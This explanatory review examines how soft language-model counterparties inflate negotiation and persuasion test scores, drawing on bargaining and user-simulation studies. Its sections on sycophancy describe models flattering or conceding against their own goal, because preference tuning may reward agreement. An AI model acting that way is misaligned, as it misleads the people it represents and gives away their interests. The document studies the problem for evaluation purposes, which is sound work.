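# Pliable language-model opponents and inflated negotiation and persuasion scores

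## How negotiation and persuasion scores are produced, and how a weak opponent can raise them

Negotiation and persuasion tests measure how well an AI system gets something from another party, such as a lower price, a signed contract, a donation or a change of opinion. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then write text of their own. Companies that would like these systems to haggle for their customers use the tests to find out which one does it best. Safety researchers use them to find out whether a system could talk people into things they ought to refuse.

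Negotiation and persuasion tests both need a counterparty. People are slow and expensive, and they behave differently each time, so testers usually use a second language model, called the *model counterparty*. This model may be *pliable*, meaning that it concedes, accepts, defers or changes its position more readily than people do in the same situation. If so, the tested system's score overstates how well it would do with people.

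### Scoring a negotiation

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test platform in which one model sold an object to another for an invented currency. The object cost the seller 40 to make, the buyer would pay up to 60, and neither knew the other's number. These numbers are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each should accept. Any price between 40 and 60 leaves both sides better off than no deal, so that interval is the *bargaining range* (many papers call it the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA). A sale creates a *surplus* of 20, which is the value of a deal beyond what the two sides would have without it. The price determines how they split the surplus. At 50, each side has a *surplus share* of one half. At 45, the seller gets 5 of the 20, or 25%, and the buyer gets the other 75%.

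GPT-4, the strongest buyer in that experiment, paid 41 on average, which gave it 95% of the surplus. This could reflect GPT-4's skill as a buyer or sellers who conceded too easily. The results suggest the second, because prices were below the midpoint of 50 for most pairs of models and all four models did about equally badly as sellers. But the experiment had no human sellers for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

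The same calculation works for any deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's surplus as the value of the deal to that party minus the value of its best alternative if talks fail. The total surplus is the sum of both parties' surpluses, and a party's share is its own surplus divided by that total. When the parties bargain over price alone, the total is fixed. When they bargain over several issues, it can grow, because an employer who cares more about salary and a candidate who cares more about the start date can each concede on the issue that matters less to them. Pliability most directly affects the share.

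Tests also differ in the opponent a model faces. In *mirror-play*, the model negotiates with a copy of itself. In *cross-play*, it negotiates with different models, as in arenas such as PieArena that rank models this way. In *human play*, it negotiates with people.

The two shares of any deal add up to one, so the average share in mirror-play is always one half, however soft the model is. The average over all the deals in a cross-play tournament is also one half. If every model in the pool conceded too easily, the league table from these model-only pairings would still look ordinary, and detecting the problem would require a comparison with people.

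### Scoring persuasion

Persuasion tests have no price, so they usually track a stated belief instead. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, follow a typical procedure. The *persuadee*, the person or model whose belief or action the persuader tries to change, reads a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" and reports agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone at 50 or below gets a persuader who argues for the claim, and anyone above 50 gets one who argues against it. They talk for a few turns, and then the persuadee answers the same question again. The score is

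(belief after − belief before) × s

where s is 1 if the persuader argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against. A persuadee who moves from 30 to 45 counts as +15, and so does one who moves from 70 to 55. As a control, some participants chat about something unrelated (whether dogs are better than cats, say) while still rating the original claim before and after, which shows how far the numbers drift without any persuasion.

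When a model is the one being persuaded, the steps are the same, but the "belief" is whatever number the model outputs when the tester asks for it. The model often gets its starting opinion from the prompt, whereas a person arrives with an opinion and a history behind it. Other tests score an action rather than a belief. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to get another to hand over money.

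### How developers make the models on both sides

Every language model starts out as a *base model*, which its developer has trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about the later stages of training, describes the result this way: "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Given the first half of a quarrel over the price of a used car, a base model will write a plausible second half. The seller might be stubborn, because many sellers in ordinary text are and the developer has not yet trained the model to help the user.

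A *chat-tuned* model is a base model with further training to be a helpful assistant. The developer first trains it to imitate good responses to instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The next step is preference tuning, in which people choose which of the model's answers they prefer. In the classic version, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a separate "reward model" learns from thousands of these rankings to score new answers as people would. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, keeping the changes small enough not to damage its command of language. Direct preference optimization, which needs less computing power, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

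A *reasoning-trained* model has had extra training to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the method as reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. For much of this training, a program checks whether the maths answer matches or the code passes its tests, so that reward doesn't depend on human taste. However, reasoning models and other models can share some of their training. The open model family Olmo 3 has an Instruct version and a Think version. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both learned from the same set of worked-out reasoning examples, then went through preference tuning and training on checkable tasks. So a model labelled "reasoning" has probably had some training to please people as well.

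*Sycophancy* is a trained tendency to agree with or please the other party, even when doing so makes the model less accurate or works against its own goal. Preference tuning could produce it, because if the people ranking answers like being agreed with, the model is rewarded for agreeing. Sycophancy appears as flattery in a chat, but in a negotiation it might lead a model playing the seller to cut its price because the buyer sounded upset.

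Pliability is broader than sycophancy, because a model can also give way for more mundane reasons, such as a simple mistake. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 (a weak and long-superseded model) misread its instructions in 20% of its games in the buying-and-selling test, taking them to mean that it should sell for exactly 40, which was its cost. A seller that does this gives the buyer the entire surplus, which raises the buyer's score just as sycophancy would.

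### Inflation, and when it changes the ranking

The *inflation* in an agent's score is its score against model counterparties minus its score against people on the same task. For example, an agent that takes 70% of the surplus against models and 55% against people has an inflation of 15 percentage points. The reservation values, number of rounds and scoring rule must be the same in both cases, or differences in them could also affect the result.

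A study of customer service did this subtraction carefully. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop requests from a customer whom a language model normally plays. They put 451 people in the customer's role across 165 tasks and left the agent, the tasks and the scoring rule alone. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with model customers, an inflation of as much as 14.2 points. The model customers volunteered information early and pushed back less when the agent went wrong. (A customer with a booking to change isn't an adversary, so there's no reason to expect a gap of the same size in bargaining.)

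An incompetent counterparty can also lower a score. Four models that their makers had specially trained to act like users, or like people generally, brought the agent's success rate below its rate with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

An agent's inflation also depends on which model plays its opponent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

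If every agent in a test gains the same 15 points from playing against models, the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. This is *level inflation*. *Rank distortion*, where the agents come out in the wrong order, requires some agents to gain more than others. If agent A would take 50% of the surplus from people and agent B would take 45%, B overtakes A once B's inflation exceeds A's by more than 5 points. A firm choosing a model to negotiate its leases can tolerate level inflation, since it only needs to pick the best one. But a safety team assessing whether a model could talk people out of their savings needs the score itself to be roughly accurate.

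In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately distorted agent rankings by telling a simulated user to go easy on one chosen agent, excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. Both the scores and the ranks shifted, and none of the four existing methods for checking the quality of simulated users detected the distortion. The study also compared six user simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced the reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users, so a correct ranking is weak evidence that the simulated users are realistic.

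Telling a counterparty to favour certain players is contrived, but a counterparty can distort a ranking without favouring any particular player if it concedes more easily to one style of play. A very simple game can show this.

### A worked example: the ultimatum game

Two players have $100 to divide. The proposer names a split. The responder either accepts, and both get their shares, or refuses, and both get nothing. Consider a proposer who keeps $90 and offers $10. If r is the share of responders who refuse that offer, the proposer earns on average

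90(1 − r)

dollars. Against responders who always accept, that's $90. If half of them refuse, it's $45, which is less than the $50 from an even split that everyone accepts. The hard offer beats the even split only if 90(1 − r) is greater than 50, which means r must be below 4/9, or about 44%.

Experimenters have known since the 1980s that people sometimes refuse low offers, even though a purely self-interested responder would always accept $10 over nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and that responders refused 16% of offers. That 16% is the wrong value for r in the formula, because it is the refusal rate for the offers people actually make, which are mostly much more generous than $10 out of $100.

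The refusal rate for a 10% offer is generally far higher, and it varies widely between groups. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which 42% of US students refused such an offer, just under the 4/9 threshold, as did 98% of Kenyan farmers. In *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption*, participants refused £1 out of £10 64% of the time after losing a contest and 74% of the time after winning one. In *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism during the acceptance of unfair offers*, the refusal rate for €1 out of €10 was 88%. At that rate, a proposer who tries to keep $90 earns about $11 on average.

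However, *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites a 2024 study by van Leeuwen and Alger in which 81% of people accepted splits as unequal as 85–15. Against them, a proposer who keeps $85 of $100 averages about $69. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that refusals become rarer as the pot grows. The median pot in their collection was only $10, so a real $100 might draw fewer refusals than the small-stakes experiments suggest. On balance, the 90–10 demand looks like a losing move against most, but not all, of the groups in these experiments.

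Now enter three very simple agents in a test. One always splits evenly, one keeps $70 and one keeps $90. With the refusal rates from CORE Econ, their average earnings are:

| Proposer keeps | Responders who always accept | US students | Kenyan farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $70 | $70.00 | $59.50 | $36.40 |
| $90 | $90.00 | $52.20 | $1.80 |

Against responders who always accept, the greediest agent wins easily. Against the students it falls to second place, and its score is inflated by $37.80. Against the farmers the ranking reverses, and the inflation is $88.20. The agent that splits evenly has no inflation in any column. The always-accepting responders applied the same rule to all three agents, and that rule happened to reward greed. Accepting $10 was still the correct move by the standards of textbook self-interest. An inflation figure means little unless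 the reader knows whether it was calculated using the students or the farmers.

A responder who accepts everything is an extreme case. When Bianchi and colleagues had models play a longer version of the game that allowed counteroffers, the player who started with the $100 averaged between about $50 and $71, depending on the pairing. Some of those games ended without a deal and left both players with nothing, more often when a GPT model was responding.

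## Three views of what a score against a model opponent shows

Suppose an agent takes 70% of the surplus in a tournament against other models, and a company wants to let it negotiate with human suppliers. On the *inflation view*, 70% overestimates the share it would take from the suppliers, because assistant models give way where people would hold out. On the *catch-up view*, 70% may be an overestimate today, but the problem will fade as the opposing models improve. On the *mismatch view*, 70% could be too high or too low, because models bargain differently from people but are not always softer.

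Few researchers hold any of these views in full. Most report a result and suggest a cause, and the result can support a view they haven't endorsed.

### The inflation view: assistants give way too easily

Zhou and colleagues state this view most clearly, in work on customer service. They conclude from their τ-bench comparison that simulated users create an "easy mode" for the agent. Moore and colleagues come close to the same position on persuasion. They describe a plain model persuadee as "excessively responsive" to a naive persuader, and found that the choice of simulated persuadee affects how persuaders rank.

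Researchers who study negotiation are more cautious. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared groups of people with groups of models in a chip-trading game, and found that the models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. They suspect three causes. Developers train assistants on cooperative conversations, which tends to reward avoiding friction. The models got no feedback on their results during the game, which may have made them passive and cautious. They may also have learned to avoid lopsided outcomes and to make generous offers to reach agreement quickly.

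Qian and colleagues warn that such models could over-compromise in competitive settings, and that more aggressive counterparts could exploit them. They don't say that tournament scores are too high, but that isn't a big step. If an agent's opponents over-compromise, the agent wins surplus that people would have kept. (The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both in versions from May 2024, so this evidence is old by the field's standards.)

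Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, make the point about training in terms of sycophancy. Their field is mechanism design, the part of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players reach good outcomes. They start from earlier research that found sycophancy in assistants from several developers and traced it partly to the human rankings used in preference tuning. A model that carries this habit into a negotiation would concede early, or accept the other side's description of what is fair, whether or not that helps it. The usual set-up may encourage this. In the paper's sample code, the model receives the opponent's messages in the slot that normally holds the user's messages.

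Classical bargaining theory treats a bad deal as a miscalculation, but a sycophantic model could calculate perfectly and still accept one. If sycophancy is the cause, making models better at calculating won't make them tougher negotiators.

Albayaydh and Zhao offer little evidence for the argument. They had two copies of a model divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one side valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other side had the opposite values. If each side takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200, for a total of 400. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 150, for a total of 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two Llama models talked freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75% to 76% of the maximum, which fits a habit of splitting things evenly because it sounds fair.

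However, a pair that failed to notice the better trade would reach the same outcome. The instructions also asked for "a division you both find acceptable", which encourages an even split. When Albayaydh and Zhao gave the agents a fixed message format, the larger model's average rose to about 83% without retraining, so at least part of its shortfall came from the set-up. The study had no human negotiators for comparison. Albayaydh and Zhao call the sycophancy explanation a plausible hypothesis that their experiments don't test.

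*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) gives an example of what may be an undeserved win. A model buyer offered $350, the model seller refused and asked for $375, and the buyer then offered less than $350 and still got a deal. According to the paper, some of its models' price-cutting moves "would stall if the counterpart were a human negotiator". That prediction is plausible, but nobody tried the move on a human seller.

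### The catch-up view: opponents improve as models do

A test with fixed questions eventually *saturates*, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and their scores no longer show which is better. Zhu and colleagues argue that PieArena is more resistant to this because "difficulty rises with the strength of the counterpart". When a better model joins the arena, every other model faces a harder opponent. There is also no answer key to learn, because the two parties produce the outcome together.

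Google makes the same case for Game Arena, a platform where models play each other at games such as chess. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* states that "difficulty increases with the opponent's intelligence", and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* repeats the idea and adds games of social deduction and calculated risk.

Zhu and colleagues and Google both say explicitly that head-to-head tests get harder as models improve, but neither says that pliability will disappear. That further claim is based on evidence that the worst concessions come from weak models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over supply contracts. The weakest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. In PieArena, too, the few models that sometimes accepted less than they could get by walking away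 were mostly older or weaker.

The view also has a sensible mechanism. A model that gives way because it can't calculate what a deal is worth should stop once it can. Stronger models also seem to claim more, as well as avoid losses. When GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini in Liang and Xu's study, it took the larger share as both buyer and seller. GPT-5 also took about 60% of the surplus from business-school students in one of PieArena's price negotiations, so its skill isn't confined to beating other models. Developers have a commercial reason to keep improving how models bargain, since customers won't put up with an agent that overpays.

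The weak point is the assumption that fewer mistakes would mean fewer concessions. Liang and Xu classified the loss-making deals as miscalculations of revenue or cost. In the earlier example, the seller's object cost 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. Better arithmetic would stop the seller from accepting 39, but not necessarily from accepting 41, a profitable price that gives the buyer nearly all the gain from the trade.

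The comparison with chess is misleading because a stronger chess player is more or less by definition harder to beat, while a negotiator can become much better at finding deals that benefit both sides and still let the other side take most of the gain. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic when playing customers, which is another reason to doubt that using newer models as opponents will be enough to fix the problem.

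### The mismatch view: models differ from people in several directions

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, come closest to this view for negotiation. They compared how people and four OpenAI models bargained over a house, and concluded that the models are either too rigid or too compliant, depending on the configuration. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the price usually fell to the seller's minimum. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the price often rose to the buyer's maximum when the prompts gave one or both parties a strong or weak position.

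A score could therefore be too high or too low. An agent would probably get a better price buying from GPT-4o-mini than from a person, but it might get a worse price selling to the model than to a person.

Shah and colleagues also say negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, which contradicts the catch-up view. But all four of their models were "mini" or "nano" versions, which developers make small so they are cheaper to run, so comparing them can't show much about the strongest models.

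The best evidence that models vary in both directions comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models on games that included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot versions of the game. Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over successive generations of Google's.

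More cooperative models don't necessarily concede more, though. In Affonso's bargaining games, they did not demand less. So the study shows that developers produce models with very different dispositions, but not that the models' pliability varies as much.

Whether a model is buying or selling also seems to matter. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found model sellers more accommodating than model buyers. In Liang and Xu's study, when a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Liang and Xu conclude that "a universal RLHF-based explanation does not fit". They reason that if reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference tuning, made every assistant favour buyers, all three companies' models would lean the same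 way.

That is a good argument against a shared bias towards buyers. But the models could still be pliable in both roles, which mirror-play can't reveal, so the inflation view could still be right.

People and models differ in what persuades them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found only slight agreement between people and models about which arguments change minds. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. The paper warns against using models' judgements in place of people's. A persuader could score well with model persuadees by citing impressive sources and then do badly with people, even if models are no easier to persuade on average.

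### What each view predicts

A finding that one model concedes more than people do would fit all three views. If the inflation view is right, most developers' models, including the newest, will also concede more than people do. If the catch-up view is right, the gap will shrink as models get stronger. If the mismatch view is right, some models, or models in some roles, will concede less than people do.

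Some of the questions can only be answered by comparing models with people. Cosentino and colleagues found that final deals between models depended heavily on the *anchor*, an early figure (usually the first offer) that pulls the final terms towards itself. First offers also pull people, so the comparison has to show whether they pull models further. Other questions require comparing models with each other. To find out what assistant training does, for example, a researcher would ideally give the same negotiation to a base model and its chat-tuned version.

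Few of these researchers have made explicit predictions, so the ones in the table follow from the reasoning behind each view. The *opponent pool* is the set of agents that an arena rates each entrant against.

| Question | Inflation view | Catch-up view | Mismatch view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do model negotiators concede more than people? | Yes, most models do, in both roles | Weaker models do, but the best don't | Some concede more and some less, depending on role and task |
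| Do first offers pull models further than people? | Yes, because agreeable models accept the other side's framing | Only models that can't work out the bargaining range for themselves | Some models follow the first offer, while others stick to a fixed target |
| Does assistant training make a model softer? | Yes, chat-tuned models concede more than their base models | Perhaps a little, but better reasoning outweighs it | It depends on the developer, and some training makes models harder |
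| Do stronger and reasoning-trained models still give way? | Yes, they make fewer mistakes but still concede too much | Less with each generation | Newer models may be softer or harder than older ones |
| Are model persuadees easier to move than people? | Yes, even with poor arguments | Strong models resist poor arguments | They respond to different arguments, so the average could go either way |
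| Which tactics work on models but not on people? | Greedy offers and persistent pressure | Tricks that exploit mistakes, which soon stop working | Different tactics for different models, and some that work on people fail |
| What do populations of similar models settle into? | Quick, accommodating deals that a greedy newcomer can exploit | Harder bargaining as stronger models replace weaker ones | Different habits, depending on which models are present |
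| How much does a rating depend on the opponent pool? | Scores fall when people join, and aggressive agents lose most | Stronger pools give ratings closer to those against people | The order changes from pool to pool, and a stronger pool need not be closer to people |
| Can tougher and more human-like opponents be built? | Yes, if developers train or instruct models to hold out | Yes, mostly by switching to newer models | Only by fitting opponents to human behaviour on each task, since toughness alone can overshoot |

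## Do model negotiators concede more than people?

Studies that compare models with people often mean different things by "conceding more". Take a house with reservation values of $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer, so the surplus is $10,000. A seller could be soft in at least four ways:

- *Size of concession* is how much of the surplus the seller gives away. At a price of $226,000, the buyer gets $9,000 of the $10,000.
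- *Timing* is how early the seller gives way, and whether it happens gradually or all at once.
- *Acceptance rate* is how often the seller says yes to offers of a given quality.
- *Accepting deals worse than walking away* is what the seller does by taking $224,000.

These measures can give conflicting results. A seller who repeats $240,000 for five turns and then drops to $225,000 concedes very late but gives up everything. A seller may also take the first offer because it is a good one.

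### Generous offers in a trading game

The closest comparison of people and models under the same rules is the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and every player started with 10 chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered to trade chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately said yes or no. If both said yes, one was picked at random to make the trade. Each player made three proposals, so a game lasted nine turns.

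A blue chip that passes from someone who values it at 20 cents to someone who values it at 90 cents creates 70 cents of surplus.

The human players were 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games in groups of three and made 1,296 proposals. Each earned $4 plus the gain from one of their two games, so they had a reason to bargain seriously. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups in which every player was the same model, and with groups of purpose-built statistical programs called Bayesian agents. They scored each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

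The results for the three-colour games were:

| Group | Share of the largest possible gain | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips given per chip received, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o groups did about as well as human groups, and the difference was not statistically significant with any number of colours. But GPT-4o proposers gave away far more chips than they received, while people traded almost one for one.

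Giving more chips isn't necessarily a concession, because five chips that the owner values at 20 cents each are worth only two green ones. The proposer's own gain is a better measure, and it also suggests that GPT-4o conceded more, since GPT-4o proposers earned about a third as much from an accepted trade as human proposers did. The groups' total gains were similar, so either the players who accepted GPT-4o's offers gained more from each trade, or there were more trades.

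GPT-4o made larger concessions than people did, but some of the difference may be due to bad arithmetic. The human players' screen showed what their chips would be worth if a proposal went through, while the models had to calculate this themselves when making proposals. Their proposal prompt also included an instruction never to propose a trade that would lose them money, but they sometimes did. In the two-colour games, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on its own accepted proposals. Asking GPT-4o to draft several proposals and then choose among them made little difference to its group's total.

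Qian and colleagues also tested two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which rarely proposed trades that would cost them money. About 90% of their offers were timid swaps of one chip for another, and their groups gained less than the human groups. The large concessions may therefore be specific to particular models from 2024.

### What a refusal shows

The way the Bayesian agents choose trades helps explain why acceptance rates are hard to interpret. Each agent keeps a probability for every combination of values that the other two players might have. For each possible trade, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that somebody would accept, and it proposes the trade with the highest product.

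Suppose the agent values red chips at 20 cents and is offering six of them. If it asks for five green chips, it gains $1.30 when another player accepts. At the start of the game, the chance that at least one other player would profit from accepting is about 88%, so the expected gain is $1.14. If it asks for eight green chips, the gain rises to $2.80 and the chance falls to about 60%, for an expected gain of $1.69. The agent therefore prefers to ask for eight, even though it expects a refusal about four times in ten. If both players refuse, it infers that neither values red chips above 67 cents and uses that in its next proposal.

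Bayesian agents achieved the highest totals even though many of their proposals were refused. The proposals were greedy, and the agents didn't know how much the others valued their chips. As responders, however, the Bayesian agents were extremely soft and accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off.

The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and people. Qian and colleagues say that the models usually accepted each other's proposals and that people refused more often, though they don't report acceptance rates. If the proposals were generous, even a stubborn responder would have accepted most of them. In the three-colour games, failed proposals would have earned the proposer an average of $0.35 when GPT-4o played and $1.83 when people did.

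These results give no evidence that GPT-4o accepted worse offers than people would have. Its responders seldom received a very greedy offer, and a fair test would give the same offers to models and people.

### Trading too early

Qian and colleagues also classed each decision by whether a better move came up later in the game. They called it "no regret" if none did, "unforced regret" if one did and the player could have made it but didn't, and "forced regret" if one did but an earlier trade had made it impossible.

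In one game, for example, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red ones, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left, a case of forced regret. In a case of unforced regret, another player turned down a trade worth 10 cents and never got a better chance.

The Bayesian agents' proposals mostly caused no regret. People and models both missed better trades that were available to them. The models also had high rates of forced regret, because they committed their chips early. This is some evidence that they conceded too soon, but it relies on hindsight. Taking $1.80 now can be sensible when nobody knows whether $2.00 will be on offer later. The analysis also left out trades that lost the player money, so it doesn't cover the models' worst concessions.

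The experiment has three limits that matter for scores against model opponents. The main models date from May 2024. The players exchanged only structured offers, so nobody could plead, flatter or bluff in words. Every group consisted entirely of people, instances of one model, or Bayesian agents, so no person could exploit a generous model.

### Rigid sellers who give everything away

The house in the four definitions comes from the study by Shah and colleagues, who focused on the pattern of offers over time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

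offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the middle of the curve, b is half the distance that the offers can travel, a is how abruptly they move, and c determines when. From this they calculated a rigidity index:

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the steepest part of the curve, also in turns. In a five-turn negotiation, the index is 0.80 if the steepest part lasts one turn and 0.20 if it lasts four.

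Despite its name, the index therefore measures timing, and a high value means that the concessions came in a short burst. The formula doesn't include b, the size of the movement, so a seller who drops in a single turn from $240,000 to $225,000 gets the same index as one who drops to $239,000.

The results from the negotiations in ordinary language show how misleading the name can be. The sellers' shares below follow from the median prices:

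| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus | Seller's rigidity index | Buyer's rigidity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.74 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most "rigid" seller, slightly more so than people, yet it got none of the $10,000 at stake in its median deal. The least "rigid" negotiator was GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues describe as over-compliant, even though it got the whole $10,000 in its median deal. They also note that it had the flattest concession curve, so its offers probably hardly moved. If it stayed near $225,000 and got the house for that price, it wasn't over-compliant.

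The paper's interpretation of the buyers' starting positions has the same problem. It reports that every model buyer anchored at $225,000, the seller's minimum, and calls this a failure to assert value. But that is the best price a buyer could get from a sensible seller, so if either side failed to assert value, it was the seller.

Even that is uncertain, because in mirror-play a low price could come from a soft seller or a hard buyer, and there is some evidence for both. Sellers run by three of the four models often showed clear softness by revealing their minimum price early, against their instructions. As for hard buyers, the prompts that Shah and colleagues print for buyers in a strong or weak position include the line "Your target price is $225,000". If the main experiment's prompts, which the researchers based on the human instructions, included the same target, the buyers may have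 pushed for a low price just because they were told to.

The index is also shaky. The paper defines it in two other ways, as the fraction of turns in which an agent repeats an offer or refuses to concede, and as one minus the share of time in which offers move faster than a chosen threshold. It isn't clear which of the three definitions produced the published values. The negotiations also lasted only about five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable numbers will fit almost any sequence of offers that short.

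The human figures come from an earlier experiment, and Shah and colleagues don't say how many of its negotiations they used. *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) describes the full dataset, which has 178 spoken negotiations (356 people) and 230 in which people could exchange only numbers (460 people).

In the numbers-only version, people took an average of 29.2 turns and made 17.9 new offers, but Shah and colleagues report 5.1 turns for the same people. They may have used a subset or counted differently, but the rigidity formula includes the number of turns, so the human rigidity values for that version need an explanation. The human price is much more reliable. Heddaya and colleagues found averages of $229,800 when people talked and $229,900 when they didn't, both very close to an even split.

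The prices are therefore the most useful result. Compared with human pairs, these four models gave the seller less and the buyer more.

### Closing more deals

Evidence from other games suggests that models often concede more than people, but much of it is weak. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviews fifteen studies of models in strategic games and concludes that, in bargaining games, models make more equal offers than people and refuse fewer unfair offers.

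The review relies heavily on abstracts and can rarely give the size of a difference. Many of its human figures come from older experiments, and two of the fifteen studies have no human comparison. Most of the models it names are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. Its table gives no refusal rate for any of the bargaining studies, so the claim about refusals, which matters most for pliability, has the least support. One of those studies compared models with records from 88,595 people and described the models as on average "statistically indistinguishable from a random human".

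Equal offers and rare refusals also need different explanations. In the ultimatum game, the textbook solution is for the proposer to offer almost nothing and for the responder to accept it. One of the reviewed studies found that models with better reasoning came closer to this solution than to human behaviour. Such a model would offer less than most people do and also accept less. It would accept $10 out of $100 because refusing would leave it with nothing, not because it tends to be agreeable. This poses a problem for the catch-up view, since better reasoning would make the model easier to exploit with low offers.

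Teo theorizes that people start from something like the textbook solution and depart from it because their capacity to compute is limited, whereas models retrieve that solution from their training text. This could explain why models refuse offers less often, but not why they make more equal offers, because the proposer in the textbook solution keeps nearly everything.

Supply-chain experiments compare more directly how readily models and people agree. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had models play suppliers and retailers negotiating a wholesale price and an order quantity, then compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. The models were more inclined to reach agreement, which raised the two sides' combined profit but potentially made the split less equal.

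In *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, a magazine account of the same research, Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026) say the models behaved as if "any agreement is better than no agreement". Like Qian and colleagues, they suspect that training is partly responsible. They also report that the models tended to accept less profitable agreements, which reduced suppliers' margins when costs rose. But the models didn't ignore their own interests. When the researchers misled supplier models into believing their costs were higher than they were, those models could end up with better terms, presumably because they held out for a price that covered the imaginary costs.

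Closing more deals is a sign of pliability only if some of those deals were worth refusing. In the house negotiation, some price always suits both sides, so failing to agree is a mistake by at least one of them. The format also affects how often people agree. Heddaya and colleagues found that people agreed 97.2% of the time when they could talk and 90.0% when they could exchange only numbers. Liang and Xu report that models bargaining over supply contracts agreed 98.9% of the time, but people might have agreed almost as often in the same task.

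Whether models seem quick to agree also depends on what they are compared with. Liang and Xu compared their models with a game-theoretic solution in which the parties settle after 1.25 rounds on average. The models took 2.98 rounds, which is slow by that standard, and the strongest took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75). These figures don't show whether people would have held out longer.

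### Deals worse than walking away

Accepting a deal that is worse than no deal is the clearest kind of failure, because it is a failure whatever split you consider fair. The evidence for the catch-up view is also strongest here. In Liang and Xu's study, almost all the loss-making contracts came from the weakest models, and the middle tier accepted them in only 0.6% of negotiations.

In Qian and colleagues' trading game, people also made some proposals that would have lost them money, though these were more common among GPT-4o's and Gemini's proposals.

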